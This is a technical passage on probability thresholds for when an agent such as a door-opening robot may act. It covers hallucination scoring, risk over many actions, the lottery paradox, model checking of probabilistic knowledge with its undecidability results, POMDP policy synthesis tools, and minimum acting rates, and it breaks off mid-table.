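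*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed successor, uses the correct pairs of threshold and penalty. Its trial gave four leading models of late 2025 4,326 factual questions, with the scoring rule stated in each prompt. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

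With a penalty of 3, the score is negative exactly when fewer than three in four of the answers given are correct. The four models' negative scores therefore mean that their success rates when they acted were below 0.75 in one condition and below 0.9 in the other. Telling an agent the threshold does not ensure that the agent meets it.

The same trial tested a safeguard in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, it lowered all four scores because it replaced some lucky guesses with abstentions.

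### Risk over many actions

A threshold that is high enough for one opening may be too low for a hundred. If 100 openings are independent and each is safe with probability 0.99, they are all safe with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

| Probability of safety at each action | All of 10 actions safe | All of 100 safe | All of 1,000 safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.366 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 |
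| 0.9995 | 0.995 | 0.951 | 0.606 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.905 |

A designer can set θ by dividing the total allowed risk by the number of actions and subtracting the result from 1. A total risk of 0.05 over 100 actions allows 0.0005 for each, so θ is 0.9995. This works even if the risks are not independent, because the probability that at least one action is unsafe is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities. At the door, two clear readings give a probability of 0.9988, which is below θ, so the robot needs a third.

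The shares of the total risk need not be equal. If 50 of the openings are easy and the robot can reach 0.9999 for each, they add only 0.005 to the total risk, so the other 50 may go ahead at 0.9991 each. The number of actions must be finite, because a robot that keeps taking the same small independent risk forever will eventually cause an accident with probability 1. A requirement that sets a total risk should therefore specify a period, such as a year of service, and the maximum number of actions in it.

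If gains and losses add up, an action worth taking once is worth taking a hundred times, and the original θ of L / (L + G) remains right for each. A higher θ makes sense when the first accident would do more than its own harm, for instance because the company would have to withdraw the robot, or when a regulator has fixed the total risk. Converting the new threshold back into stakes is a useful check. A writer who sets it at 0.9995 is treating one unsafe opening as 1,999 times as bad as a safe one is good.

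### Several conditions and the lottery paradox

The same arithmetic applies when one action depends on several conditions. If two independent conditions each hold with probability 0.992, both hold with probability of about 0.984, which is below a threshold of 0.99. The shortfall grows with the number of conditions. Ten independent conditions that each hold with probability 0.99 all hold with probability of only about 0.904.

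An extreme version of this is the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961. A lottery has 1,000 tickets, and exactly one will win. Anybody who accepts every claim with a probability of at least 0.99 accepts, for each ticket, that it will lose. If accepting two claims commits a person to accepting both together, that person must also accept that no ticket will win, which is false. Avoiding this contradiction requires giving up one of the two principles, and a threshold rule gives up the one about combining claims.

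A robot can face this paradox when opening doors. Suppose a watchman is in one of 200 rooms, each equally likely, and the robot has no sensor to detect which. Each room is empty with probability 0.995, so at θ = 0.99 the robot may open any one door. A command to open all 200 doors at once would pass a separate test for each door, even though the watchman is certain to be behind one of them.

Opening the doors one at a time still leaves a large risk. Each empty room makes each remaining room slightly more likely to hold the watchman, and the robot loses its permission once fewer than 100 rooms remain. By then it may have opened 101 doors, all with permission, and the chance that one of them hits the watchman is 101 / 200, just over a half.

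The threshold should therefore apply to the probability that all the conditions hold together. If nobody can calculate that joint probability for the ten conditions, a threshold of 0.999 on each is enough to guarantee that it is at least 0.99, because the separate risks add up to at most 0.01. This can be stricter than necessary. If all ten conditions fail in a power cut, which has probability 0.01, and hold otherwise, then each has probability 0.99 and so does the conjunction, so the action meets a joint threshold of 0.99 but not the separate thresholds of 0.999.

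A conclusion that follows from a single premise meets any probability threshold that the premise meets. If A logically implies B, then B holds whenever A does, so B is at least as probable as A. A robot that is confident enough that the whole corridor is clear is also confident enough that the stretch in front of it is clear. A reviewer can therefore replace a complicated safety condition with a simpler one that implies it. The original condition will still meet the threshold whenever the simpler one does, though the robot may act less often.

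Applying the threshold separately to each alternative that would satisfy a condition can also be too strict. Rothschild and Spectre point out that a disjunction can reach a threshold when neither of its parts does. Suppose the room is empty with probability 0.985, and with probability 0.01 someone is sitting in it out of the door's reach. Neither probability reaches 0.99, but opening the door is safe in both cases, and their combined probability is 0.995. The requirement should apply the threshold to the whole condition, that the door will hit nobody.

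### Whether expected utility would do better

An obvious objection to thresholds is that they take no account of how bad the harm is. Suppose a safe opening gains 1, knocking over a vase loses 10, and hitting a person loses 1,000. An agent that maximises expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, then disagrees with a single threshold of 0.99 in two of these three cases:

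| What may be behind the door | Probability | Threshold of 0.99 | Expected utility of opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| a vase | 0.005 | may open | 0.945 |
| a person | 0.005 | may open | −4.005 |
| a vase | 0.02 | may not open | 0.78 |

The hazards in the first two rows are equally probable, so no threshold on the probability of "no accident" can permit one and forbid the other. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their scoring, which treats all wrong answers alike. In the later paper's example, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing the capacity limit of a lift.

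Giving each hazard its own threshold solves part of the problem. The formula gives 10/11 (0.909) for the vase and 1,000/1,001 (0.999) for the person, and these thresholds produce the same verdicts as expected utility in all three rows.

Separate limits for each hazard can still fail when one door has both hazards. Suppose opening it breaks a vase with probability 0.05 or hits a person with probability 0.0006, but never both. Each risk is within its limit (0.0909 for the vase and 0.000999 for the person), but the expected utility of opening the door is 0.9494 − 0.5 − 0.6, or about −0.15. The agent can instead divide each risk by its limit and open the door only if the results add up to at most 1. Here they are 0.55 and 0.60, which add up to 1.15, so the agent leaves the door shut. With a short list of hazards that exclude one another, this rule agrees exactly with expected utility. When severity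 varies continuously, as with the speed of an impact, a list can only approximate expected utility.

Defenders of thresholds reply that a threshold can be audited, because an inspector with the log and the model can recompute the probability and compare it with θ. Kalai and colleagues similarly point out in the 2025 paper that comparing a model's accuracy and error rates across thresholds shows whether it adjusts its answers as it should. This argument works against an agent that has its own table of utilities, since two suppliers could follow the same instruction, "maximise expected utility", with different tables. The argument is weak if the requirement itself fixes G and L, because expected utility is then just as easy to check.

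Another argument for a threshold is that it needs no full utility function. Kalai and colleagues call it impractical to match penalties to real-world harms, which vary with the question, the application and the users, and argue that a stated threshold allows objective grading even if it is arbitrary. This is a good reason to use a threshold in a test that compares models, but a weaker one for using it to decide when an agent may act, because any θ implies a ratio between loss and gain whether or not the writer thought about it. If the only harm is injury to a person, θ = 0.99 treats one injury as equal in weight to 99 successful deliveries. Few writers would accept that ratio, and those who wouldn't should raise θ.

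Simeone defends the threshold differently, by deriving it from caution. An agent may care about its value-at-risk, the utility it can guarantee with probability 1 − α, rather than its average utility. Opening the door guarantees the gain G if the probability of safety is at least 1 − α, and otherwise only the loss L. Not opening guarantees 0. An agent that maximises value-at-risk therefore opens exactly when the probability of safety is at least θ = 1 − α. This threshold does not depend on the size of L, so the defence describes the attitude behind a single threshold but does not answer the objection.

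The best argument for a threshold is that the people who gain from an action may not be the ones who bear its risk. Under expected utility, a large enough gain justifies almost any risk. If the parcel were worth 150 and hitting a person cost 99, the robot should open the door at a probability of safety of 0.4. The company would get the 150, while the person behind the door would bear the risk. With a fixed θ, a more valuable parcel can't justify putting that person at greater risk.

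The objection therefore applies to a single θ for hazards of different severity, but not to a separate threshold for each kind of harm, with the thresholds combined where several harms are possible at once. The agent can still use expected utility to choose among the actions these thresholds permit.

### The jump at the threshold

A threshold also makes permission to act change abruptly. At θ = 0.99 the robot may open the door at a probability of 0.9901 but not at 0.9899, though the two situations are practically the same. Some jump is unavoidable. If permission to act at one probability always extended to a slightly lower one, repeating the step would eventually permit the agent to act at zero. Rothschild and Spectre make the corresponding point about the row of coins. Each coin is only slightly less likely to stay unflipped than the next, and a threshold blocks the chain of small steps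 from the last coin to the first.

The abrupt switch at θ from forbidding an action to permitting it does little harm if θ matches the stakes. Suppose opening the door gains 1 if it is safe and loses 99 if it isn't. If p is the probability that it is safe, opening the door is worth 100p − 99, which is −0.01 at p = 0.9899 and +0.01 at p = 0.9901, so a wrong decision this close to θ = 0.99 makes almost no difference. But if the true loss is 999, the right threshold is 0.999, and opening the door at p = 0.9901 is worth −8.9. The remedy is then to correct θ, because softening the boundary around 0.99 would leave it in the wrong place.

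Writers should specify that the comparison with the threshold uses the unrounded probability or the odds. If the threshold is 0.99, for example, a supplier who rounds before comparing will pass a case with a probability of 0.9899, which the requirement forbids.

A gentler action can replace one large jump in behavior with two smaller ones. Suppose the robot can also open the door slowly, which cuts the gain from 1 to 0.9 and the loss from 99 to 9. The threshold for opening slowly is 9 / 9.9, or 0.909. The threshold for opening at full speed also changes, because the alternative is now opening slowly instead of keeping the door shut. Full speed gains an extra 0.1 if the room is empty and loses an extra 90 if it is not, so its threshold is 90 / 90.1, or 0.9989. The robot should keep the door shut before any reading, open it slowly after one or two clear readings, and open it at full speed only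 after three.

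## Checking the requirement by machine

A person can check the door example by hand, but a controller with dozens of sensors and variables can reach too many situations for that. Engineers then use model checking, in which software decides whether a finite model of the system satisfies a formula expressing the rule. If it doesn't, the software usually returns a counterexample, such as a history in which the agent breaks the rule.

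For a probability threshold, the model is a partially observed Markov chain that includes the agent's program, with a label "acts" on the states in which the agent performs the action. The formula is

AG (acts → P(safe) ≥ θ).

AG means "at every point of every run", and P(safe) is the agent's probability of safety given its local state. The local state contains either all the agent's observations so far (perfect recall) or only the current time and latest observation (clock semantics). Below, "safe" is a fact about the present, such as "the room is empty".

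### Checking a bounded number of steps

If the requirement covers a fixed number of steps, a computer can go through every sequence of observations that the agent might have made. Call such a sequence a history. Huang, Luo and van der Meyden (2011), in *Symbolic Model Checking of Probabilistic Knowledge*, give the calculation for perfect recall. Let P(h, s) be the prior probability that the agent's history is h and the chain is now in state s. At time 0, P(o, s) is the initial probability of s if s produces the observation o, and 0 otherwise. If the agent then observes o′, the new value is

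P(h o′, s) = sum over all states t of P(h, t) × (probability of moving from t to s)

if s produces o′, and 0 otherwise. The agent's probability of safety after h is the sum of P(h, s) over the safe states, divided by the sum over all states.

The checker therefore keeps one number per state. For each possible next observation, it moves these numbers one step along the chain and sets the number to 0 for every state that doesn't fit the observation. Wherever the agent acts, the checker divides the sum for the safe states by the sum for all states and compares the result with θ. Some programs also divide every number by the total after each step, which keeps the numbers from becoming too small for computer arithmetic and doesn't change any verdict.

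At the door, the numbers for an empty and an occupied room start at 0.9 and 0.1. A clear reading changes them to 0.855 and 0.01, and an alarm after that changes them to 0.04275 and 0.009. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives the probability of an empty room, 0.04275 / 0.05175 = 0.826, as before.

The same procedure takes much less computation under clock semantics. It needs only one list of numbers for each time, because it doesn't separate the runs by their earlier observations. For each observation after which the agent acts, the checker then compares prior probabilities as described earlier, which requires no division.

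Under perfect recall, each step multiplies the number of histories by the number of possible observations. With two possible readings, thirty steps give more than a billion histories, whereas clock semantics gives 60 cases, two for each time. With ten possible readings, nine steps give a billion histories.

### The door with four readings

Suppose the robot takes four readings of a room that doesn't change. There are 16 histories, but the order of the readings makes no difference to the odds, so there are only five distinct probabilities:

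| Clear readings out of four | Number of histories | Share of runs | Probability that the room is empty | May the robot open at θ = 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.7331 | 0.99999 | yes |
| 3 | 4 | 0.1547 | 0.9977 | yes |
| 2 | 6 | 0.0170 | 0.715 | no |
| 1 | 4 | 0.0296 | 0.014 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0656 | 0.00009 | no |

Suppose a program opens the door after the fourth reading if the last two readings are clear. It opens after four of the 16 histories, and three of these contain at least three clear readings and pass the test. The fourth is "alarm, alarm, clear, clear", where the probability that opening is safe is 0.715, so the checker reports it as a counterexample. This history occurs in fewer than three runs in a thousand, and the program's success rate is 0.9988, so an inspector who only counted unsafe openings would probably miss the problem.

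If the robot can store only its last two readings, the checker uses clock semantics and the same program passes. The checker treats "alarm, alarm, clear, clear" and "clear, clear, clear, clear" as the same case, and the probability for that case is 0.9988.

A checker can merge histories that lead to the same probabilities for the states, because what happens later depends only on those probabilities. For thirty readings of the unchanging room, this leaves 31 cases at the last step instead of a billion. The saving can disappear if people can enter and leave. In the earlier variant with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.09, a clear reading followed by an alarm gives 0.727 and the reverse order gives 0.859. All 16 histories have different probabilities there, and none can be merged.

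### Storing the histories compactly

Huang and colleagues store the numbers P(h, s) in decision diagrams instead of listing the histories one by one. A decision diagram works like a tree of yes-or-no questions with identical parts merged. For four readings at the door, a full tree has 15 questions of the form "was this reading clear?" and 16 leaves. In the unchanging room, only the number of clear readings so far matters, so merging reduces the tree to 10 questions and five leaves.

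How much a diagram saves depends on the order of its questions. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases, though good heuristics exist. A diagram may also be no smaller than the full table. Some such technique is needed because a chain with |S| states can have up to |S|ᵈ paths of length d, and |S| doubles with every yes-or-no variable in the design. Twenty such variables give about a million states.

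The algorithm handles formulas about one agent's knowledge and probability at exactly d steps from the start. A threshold rule for the first ten steps therefore takes eleven checks, one for each time from 0 to 10. Huang and colleagues implemented the algorithm in MCK, a model checker for logics of knowledge, and used it to verify properties of two security protocols.

One example is David Chaum's dining cryptographers protocol. Three cryptographers want to find out whether one of them or the US National Security Agency paid for dinner, without revealing which cryptographer it was if one of them paid. Each pair of neighbours secretly tosses a coin, and each cryptographer announces whether the two coins he can see match, lying if he paid. An odd number of "different" announcements means that a cryptographer paid. The secrecy requirement is naturally written as a threshold. If a cryptographer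 who didn't pay thought beforehand that the other two were equally likely to have paid, his probability for each of them should be at most 1/2 after the announcements.

### Unbounded time under perfect recall

Some agents have no natural limit on the number of steps they take. For example, a robot may be able to take any number of readings, and its designer may want to know that it will never break the rule. The procedure above can't establish this by itself, because new histories keep appearing.

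Van der Meyden and Patra prove that such questions are undecidable in general under perfect recall. Their proof uses the simple formula EF (P(p) > c), which means that some run leads to a point where the agent's probability of the fact p is above c. No algorithm can correctly decide for every chain whether the chain satisfies this formula.

The proof uses probabilistic automata. Such an automaton has a finite set of states and an alphabet, and each letter has a table of probabilities for moving between states. After reading a word, the automaton is in one of its "final" states with probability f(word). The emptiness problem is to decide whether any word has f(word) > λ for a given λ, and it has long been known to be undecidable.

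Van der Meyden and Patra turn any such automaton into a partially observed Markov chain. For example, a person moves between several places. At each step, a loudspeaker calls out one of N commands, picked at random with equal probability, and the person moves according to that command's table. A robot hears the commands but can't see the person. The places are the automaton's states, the commands are its letters, and the fact p is "the person is behind the door", which corresponds to the final states.

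The construction works because every sequence of k commands has the same probability, 1/Nᵏ, wherever the person starts. Hearing a command therefore changes the robot's probabilities only through the movement it causes, and after each sequence of commands the robot's probability that the person is behind the door is exactly f(word). A point where this probability is above λ is reachable if and only if the automaton has a word with f(word) > λ. An algorithm for the formula would therefore also solve the emptiness problem, which no algorithm can do.

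Because the theorem is about reaching a high probability, it doesn't directly cover the threshold rule, which forbids acting when the probability of safety is low. The following derivation, which is not in van der Meyden and Patra's paper, connects the two. Suppose the robot acts at every step, "safe" means that the person is not behind the door, and θ = 1 − λ. Then the robot breaks the rule if and only if it reaches a point where its probability that the person is behind the door is above λ.

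This is nearly the formula from the theorem, except for how it treats the initial states. A chain satisfies EF (P(p) > λ) only if a point where P(p) > λ is reachable from every initial state, whereas the rule is broken if such a point is reachable from even one. The two conditions coincide in the loudspeaker chain, though not in general, because any sequence of commands can occur wherever the person starts, and the robot's probability depends only on the commands. The robot also has a probability before the first command, whereas the emptiness problem considers only words with at least one letter. This difference disappears if the person starts in an extra place away from the door, from which the first command moves them with the same overall probabilities as before.

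With these adjustments, an algorithm that checked the threshold rule for every chain would solve the emptiness problem, so no such algorithm exists. Huang and Kwiatkowska (2016), in *Model Checking Probabilistic Knowledge*, state a reduction of the same form, from the emptiness problem to the question of whether a system violates "always, the agent's probability of not-p is at least 1 − λ".

A robot that acts only once is no easier to check. Suppose that at each step a bell rings with probability 1/2, independently of where the person is, and the robot opens the door the first time the bell rings. The robot's probability at that moment is still f(word), where word is the sequence of commands it has heard, so the same argument applies.

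A designer still has several options despite the undecidability. Searching longer and longer histories will eventually find a violation if one exists, but otherwise the search may never end. The strict rule is decidable under perfect recall, because whether the agent knows that the action is safe depends only on which states are possible. A finite chain has only finitely many sets of states, whereas the agent's probabilities can take infinitely many values. A threshold of exactly 1 on a fact about the present is equivalent to the strict rule, so it is decidable too.

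The theorem also concerns arbitrary programs. A robot that calculates the probability that acting is safe, and acts only if the result is at least θ, satisfies the rule by design, provided that its model and arithmetic are correct. There is then no need to search its histories, but the robot has to do the calculation while it runs.

### Clock semantics and the value of θ

Under clock semantics the difficulty is different. The simplest case is a blind robot, which observes only the time and acts at every step. Its probability of safety at time n is the prior probability that the chain is in a safe state at that time. Checking the requirement means deciding whether this probability is at least θ for every n.

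Answering that question for every chain would settle the Skolem problem, which asks whether a given linear recurrence ever reaches 0. A linear recurrence is a sequence in which each term is a fixed combination of the terms before it. For example, uₙ₊₂ = uₙ₊₁ − 2uₙ, starting from 1 and 1, gives 1, 1, −1, −3, −1, 5, 7, −3, −17 and so on. This sequence never reaches 0, because all its terms are odd. But when van der Meyden and Patra wrote in 2015, the general problem had been open since the 1930s, and researchers had solved it only for recurrences in which each term depends on only a few earlier terms.

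The link to Markov chains comes from a result of Akshay and colleagues, which van der Meyden and Patra use. Given a linear recurrence v, one can compute a chain, a set of its states and a constant c such that the probability of being in that set at time n is above c exactly when vₙ > 0. For any linear recurrence u of whole numbers, vₙ = 1 − uₙ² is also a linear recurrence, and it is positive exactly where uₙ = 0. If we label the set of states "unsafe" and let θ be 1 − c, the blind robot breaks the threshold rule exactly if u is ever 0. A program that could check the rule for every chain and every θ would therefore solve the Skolem problem.

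A general method for checking the rule under clock semantics would therefore be a mathematical breakthrough. The rule could still be decidable, because the Skolem problem may turn out to be decidable.

The value of θ matters because the hard cases arise at particular thresholds. Suppose the room starts empty and people come and go with the probabilities used earlier, 0.01 and 0.09. The probability that it is empty after n steps is

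0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ,

which falls towards 0.9 but never reaches it. The blind robot's compliance depends on θ as follows:

| θ | Does the rule hold at all times? | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | no | the probability is below 0.91 from step 22 |
| 0.9001 | no | the probability is below 0.9001 from step 66 |
| 0.9 | yes | the formula, but no finite number of steps |
| 0.89 | yes | the probability soon stays close to 0.9, and the earlier steps can be checked one by one |

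Calculating the probability for more and more steps settles every threshold except θ = 0.9, where the margin shrinks towards zero. Here the formula is simple enough to show that the margin is always positive. In a larger chain, the difference between the probability and its limit can be a sum of terms that oscillate and shrink at different rates. If the largest term keeps coming close to zero, the smaller ones may determine whether the probability dips below θ at some very late step.

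Beauquier, Rabinovich and Slissenko used this observation to prove a positive result in 2006. In their logic, one can compare the prior probability of an event with a constant, at any time or at all times. For every ε > 0, they compute a set of thresholds with total size at most ε, and checking is decidable for every rational threshold outside that set. The excluded thresholds lie close to the values that probabilities in the chain approach in the long run. The problem is also decidable at a threshold of 0, because the answer depends only on whether a path to the event exists. For a blind agent, a threshold of 0 corresponds to θ = 1.

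Their logic doesn't include an agent's probability given what it sees. Including it under clock semantics would require comparing two prior probabilities. Van der Meyden and Patra announced that they had extended the result to agents' probabilities under clock semantics and reduced the set of excluded thresholds.

They also show that checking is undecidable, even for one fixed chain with four states, if a formula may multiply and add probabilities from different times. Probabilities in that chain can represent both (1/2)ⁿ and n × (1/2)ⁿ, and a formula can combine these to express any polynomial equation in whole numbers. No algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. The threshold rule doesn't need such formulas, but a requirement that relates an agent's confidence on different days might.

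A writer can avoid all these problems by giving the requirement an end date. A robot with a service life of 10,000 steps and a fixed amount of memory needs only a bounded check under clock semantics, with the memory included in its observation. If the rule has to hold forever, it is worth calculating the long-run probabilities first. In the example, a robot that must satisfy θ = 0.9 has no margin in the long run, so any increase in the rate at which people enter would break the rule. That is a good reason to change the design even if the robot passes the check.

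### Fragments that can be checked and the tools

Huang and Kwiatkowska looked for a useful class of requirements that remains decidable under perfect recall, even for unbounded time. In their class, a formula may only concern whether one agent's confidence in a fact is "limit-sure", meaning that it passes the threshold 1 − ε for every ε > 0. The fact must also be a "resource proposition", which has the same value in all initial states and changes at most once in a run. An example is "the machine has failed", which starts false and, once true, stays true.

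One requirement of this form is that whenever a failure occurs, the component monitoring the machine must eventually become arbitrarily confident that it has occurred. Checking formulas in Huang and Kwiatkowska's class is PSPACE-complete, so a computer can do it with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, though the time needed may grow exponentially. Ordinary temporal logic without probabilities has the same complexity, but there the difficulty comes from long formulas. Checking Huang and Kwiatkowska's class remains PSPACE-complete even when the formula is fixed and only the system grows.

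The class covers the door example only if we change the model. The truth of "the room is occupied" differs between the initial states, so it is not a resource proposition. It becomes one if every run starts with an empty room, somebody enters at the first step with probability 0.1, and nobody enters or leaves afterwards. The method could then establish whether a robot that keeps reading will become arbitrarily sure whether the room is occupied, but it would not check a threshold of 0.99.

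Huang and Kwiatkowska's models also allow choices without probabilities, in the style of Halpern and Tuttle's adversaries. An agent then has confidence of at least h only if its probability is at least h for every way of making those choices that fits its observations. This resembles requiring the probability to meet the threshold under every prior in a set.

The tools fall into two families, and neither covers the threshold rule completely. MCK and MCMAS are model checkers for knowledge. *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2007) describes MCK as the first model checker to support a logic of time and knowledge. It reports that such tools can verify the dining cryptographers protocol with eight or more participants, where the model has about 10³⁶ states, but that figure is for knowledge without probabilities. For probabilities, MCK has the bounded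 procedure of Huang and colleagues, which *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) still cites.

The probabilistic model checkers PRISM and Storm calculate how likely a run is to have some property, such as reaching an unsafe state, as seen from outside the system. Fu, Turrini and colleagues (2018), in *Model Checking Probabilistic Epistemic Logic for Probabilistic Multiagent Systems*, took a step towards combining such tools with those that check what agents know. They extended an existing model checker with an algorithm for a logic that covers both knowledge and probability, and tested it on examples from the International Probabilistic Planning Competition.

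The three requirements therefore differ in how easy they are to check. The whole-run and success-rate requirements only need prior probabilities. For an agent with finite memory, a tool like Storm can compute the share of runs without an unsafe action by solving a system of linear equations, which takes polynomial time even when the runs are infinite. If the agent acts at most once, the success rate is the ratio of two probabilities computed this way. No general method exists for checking the per-action requirement under perfect recall.

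A probabilistic model checker can still help check the per-action requirement over a bounded period under clock semantics. For each time and each observation after which the agent acts, it can calculate the two prior probabilities to compare.

### Finding a policy instead of checking one

A designer may want a computer to find a program that meets the threshold, rather than check a given one. The model is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is like a partially observed Markov chain except that the agent chooses an action at each step and the transition probabilities depend on that action. A policy prescribes an action for every history of observations and actions.

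In *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) study the threshold-safety problem, which is to find a policy that avoids a set of bad states forever with probability above α. This is a whole-run requirement, with "above" instead of "at least". The problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can always find such a policy or correctly report that none exists.

They nevertheless prove that finite memory is enough. If any policy keeps the agent safe with probability above α, then so does one that a device with finitely many memory states can carry out. Let W be the set of beliefs from which some policy can stay safe with probability 1, where a belief is the agent's probability distribution over the states. The proof has three steps:

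- A single policy with finite memory keeps the agent safe with probability 1 from every belief in W.
- Under any policy, the probability of staying safe forever without ever reaching W is zero. A policy that stays safe with probability above α must therefore reach W with probability above α.
- The probability of reaching W within d steps rises towards the probability of ever reaching it as d increases, so for some finite d it is already above α.

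The new policy copies the original one for d steps, which takes a finite amount of memory, and switches to the safe policy as soon as it reaches W. If it hasn't reached W after d steps, it can do anything, because the runs that reached W already have enough probability. This argument requires the original policy to reach W with probability strictly above α. If the probability were exactly α, and reached only in the limit, there may be no finite d that is enough.

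The theorem doesn't contradict undecidability, because it gives no bound on how much memory the policy needs. A computer could try all finite controllers in order of size, checking each in polynomial time. It would eventually find one that works if one exists, but would search forever if none does.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose a faster search, called CPLUS, which combines a planner with a model checker. The planner, DESPOT, estimates the best action after a given history by sampling possible futures. It is fast but gives no guarantee. CPLUS queries DESPOT about a few short histories and generalises the answers into a small controller, using a method based on Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning automata. The model checker, Storm, then calculates the controller's exact probability of staying safe. If that is too low, Storm returns a set of unsafe paths whose total probability is too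 high. CPLUS looks for a point on these paths where the controller and the planner choose different actions, adds this case to its table and builds a new controller.

In a small example, a robot must move around a grid without leaving it, and each move fails with probability 0.1, leaving the robot where it is. The threshold is 0.7. The first controller always moves right, and Storm rejects it because four successful moves, which have probability 0.9⁴ = 0.656, take the robot off the grid. The next controller, which has four memory states, moves right three times and then goes up and down between two safe cells. Storm accepts it because it succeeds with probability at least 0.9³ = 0.729.

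DESPOT maximises rewards that count for less the later they come, so Chakraborty and colleagues give an accident a reward of −1 and everything else a reward of 0. The resulting value only approximates the probability of safety, and they did not measure the error for each example. The error can stop CPLUS from finding a controller, but it can't make CPLUS accept a bad one, because Storm's final check doesn't use the planner's estimates. CPLUS is certain to succeed if the planner follows a finite-memory policy that beats the threshold by a small margin.

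They compared CPLUS with Storm's own method, which explores beliefs up to a cut-off, and with PAYNT, which searches through controllers of increasing size. Each tool had up to ten minutes per problem:

| Problem | Threshold | CPLUS | PAYNT | Storm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid holes in 20 random grids | 0.2 | all 20 | all 20 | no useful policy |
| The same 20 grids | 0.5 | 8 | 19 | no useful policy |
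| Go right 50 times, then down | 0.99 | 53 memory states, 139 seconds | no result | probability 1 in a second |
| Guess which of five cards is missing | 0.5 | 118 memory states, 45 seconds | no result | probability 0.85 in 8 seconds |
| Guess which of five cards is duplicated | 0.5 | no result | no result | probability 0.51 in 93 seconds |

No tool was best on every problem. In the grids, a controller with a single memory state was usually enough, and PAYNT found it in about a hundredth of a second, while Storm examined millions of beliefs without finding a useful policy. PAYNT failed when the controller needed many memory states, and CPLUS did poorly when there were many possible observations. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend using the tools together.

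The thresholds for avoiding the holes were 0.2 and 0.5, far too low for a robot near people. The 0.99 in the table is for reaching a goal, and CPLUS needed a limit of 100 steps for that problem.

A controller from CPLUS also satisfies only the whole-run requirement, so it may sometimes act when its probability of safety is low. Bounded policy synthesis enforces a threshold at each step but plans only for a limited number of steps. Alternatively, a designer can treat the memory state of a CPLUS controller as part of what the agent observes, then run the bounded procedure over the robot's service life to find any step at which the controller acts when its probability of safety is below θ.

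## Keeping the agent able to act

A robot that never opens a door passes every check in the previous section, because the threshold rule applies only when the robot acts. Every requirement of the form "act only if" has this flaw, including the strict rule. A supplier can meet any θ by delivering a robot that stands still, or one that opens one door in a thousand.

The remedy is a companion requirement that sets a minimum acting rate, the share of runs in which the agent acts. A minimum of 0.8 is sensible in offices where nine rooms in ten are empty, but in a hospital where one room in ten is empty, a robot could reach it only by opening doors on people. It is therefore better to count only the runs in which the action would be safe. The requirement also needs a deadline, because without one a robot could put off opening the door forever without breaking the requirement. For example, it could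 be "If the room is empty, the robot opens the door within one minute in at least 80 per cent of cases." To check this, an inspector has to find out whether anybody was behind the doors that stayed shut, for example by running a trial with rooms that staff have cleared.

### When the two requirements conflict

A threshold and a minimum acting rate can be jointly impossible. One limit holds for every sensor. The robot cannot open safely in more runs than there are runs with an empty room, so

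acting rate × success rate ≤ probability that the room is empty.

A robot that meets the threshold at every opening, and does not choose at random, has a success rate of at least θ. At θ = 0.99, its acting rate is therefore at most 0.9 / 0.99, or 0.909, so a company cannot get an acting rate of 0.95 over all rooms at that threshold.

The sensor usually sets a tighter limit. Suppose the robot takes a fixed number of readings and opens only if all of them are clear:

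| Readings, all of which must be clear | Confidence when it opens | Acting rate | Share of empty rooms it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.988 | 0.865 | 95 per cent |
| 2 | 0.9988 | 0.813 | 90 per cent |
| 3 | 0.99987 | 0.772 | 86 per cent |
| 4 | 0.99999 | 0.733 | 81 per cent |

Each extra reading prevents 90% of the remaining unsafe openings and 5% of the remaining safe ones. This is worthwhile when an unsafe opening is 99 times as bad as a safe one is good, but the agent acts less often with each added reading.

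Gathering more evidence need not make the robot act less often, however. The loss in the table comes from requiring every reading to be clear, which is stricter than θ = 0.99 once the robot has four readings. Three clear readings and one alarm give a probability of 0.9977 that the room is empty, which meets the threshold. If the robot also opens rooms in that case, its acting rate rises from 0.733 to 0.888, and it opens 98.6 per cent of the empty rooms. It then acts more often than the robot that needs two clear readings out of two, and opens fewer occupied rooms (370 per million rooms visited, against 1,000). It is slower, though, because it always takes four readings.

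The same reasoning shows whether a safety threshold is compatible with a required acting rate. The designer lists the records the robot can have when it must decide, keeps those whose probability of safety is at least θ, and adds up the fractions of runs in which they occur. No robot that meets the threshold can act more often than that total. With exactly two readings and θ = 0.99, only "clear, clear" qualifies, so the highest possible acting rate is 0.813. At θ = 0.999 no record qualifies and the highest rate is 0. Adding a reading can lower the total. With exactly three readings at θ = 0.99 it is 0.772, because two clear readings and an alarm give a probability of safety of only 0.978.

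### Thresholds that no evidence can reach

A fault that affects all the readings at once limits how confident the robot can become, as the person sitting out of the sensor's sight did. Suppose there is a 0.001 probability that somebody mounted the sensor facing another room, which is always empty. The readings would then look like those from an empty room even if someone were behind the door.

The prior probability that the robot's room is occupied and the sensor points elsewhere is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. No readings can therefore raise the odds of an empty room above 0.9 / 0.0001, or 9,000 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.99989. A threshold of 0.9999 requires odds of 9,999 to 1, so the door never opens.

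A sensor that has jammed and always reports "clear" behaves differently, because a working sensor gives a false alarm about once in twenty readings. The table gives the probability that the room is empty after an unbroken series of clear readings:

| Clear readings | No fault possible | Chance of 0.001 that the sensor points elsewhere | Chance of 0.001 that the sensor has jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
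| 2 | 0.99877 | 0.99866 | 0.99865 |
| 4 | 0.99999 | 0.99988 | 0.99985 |
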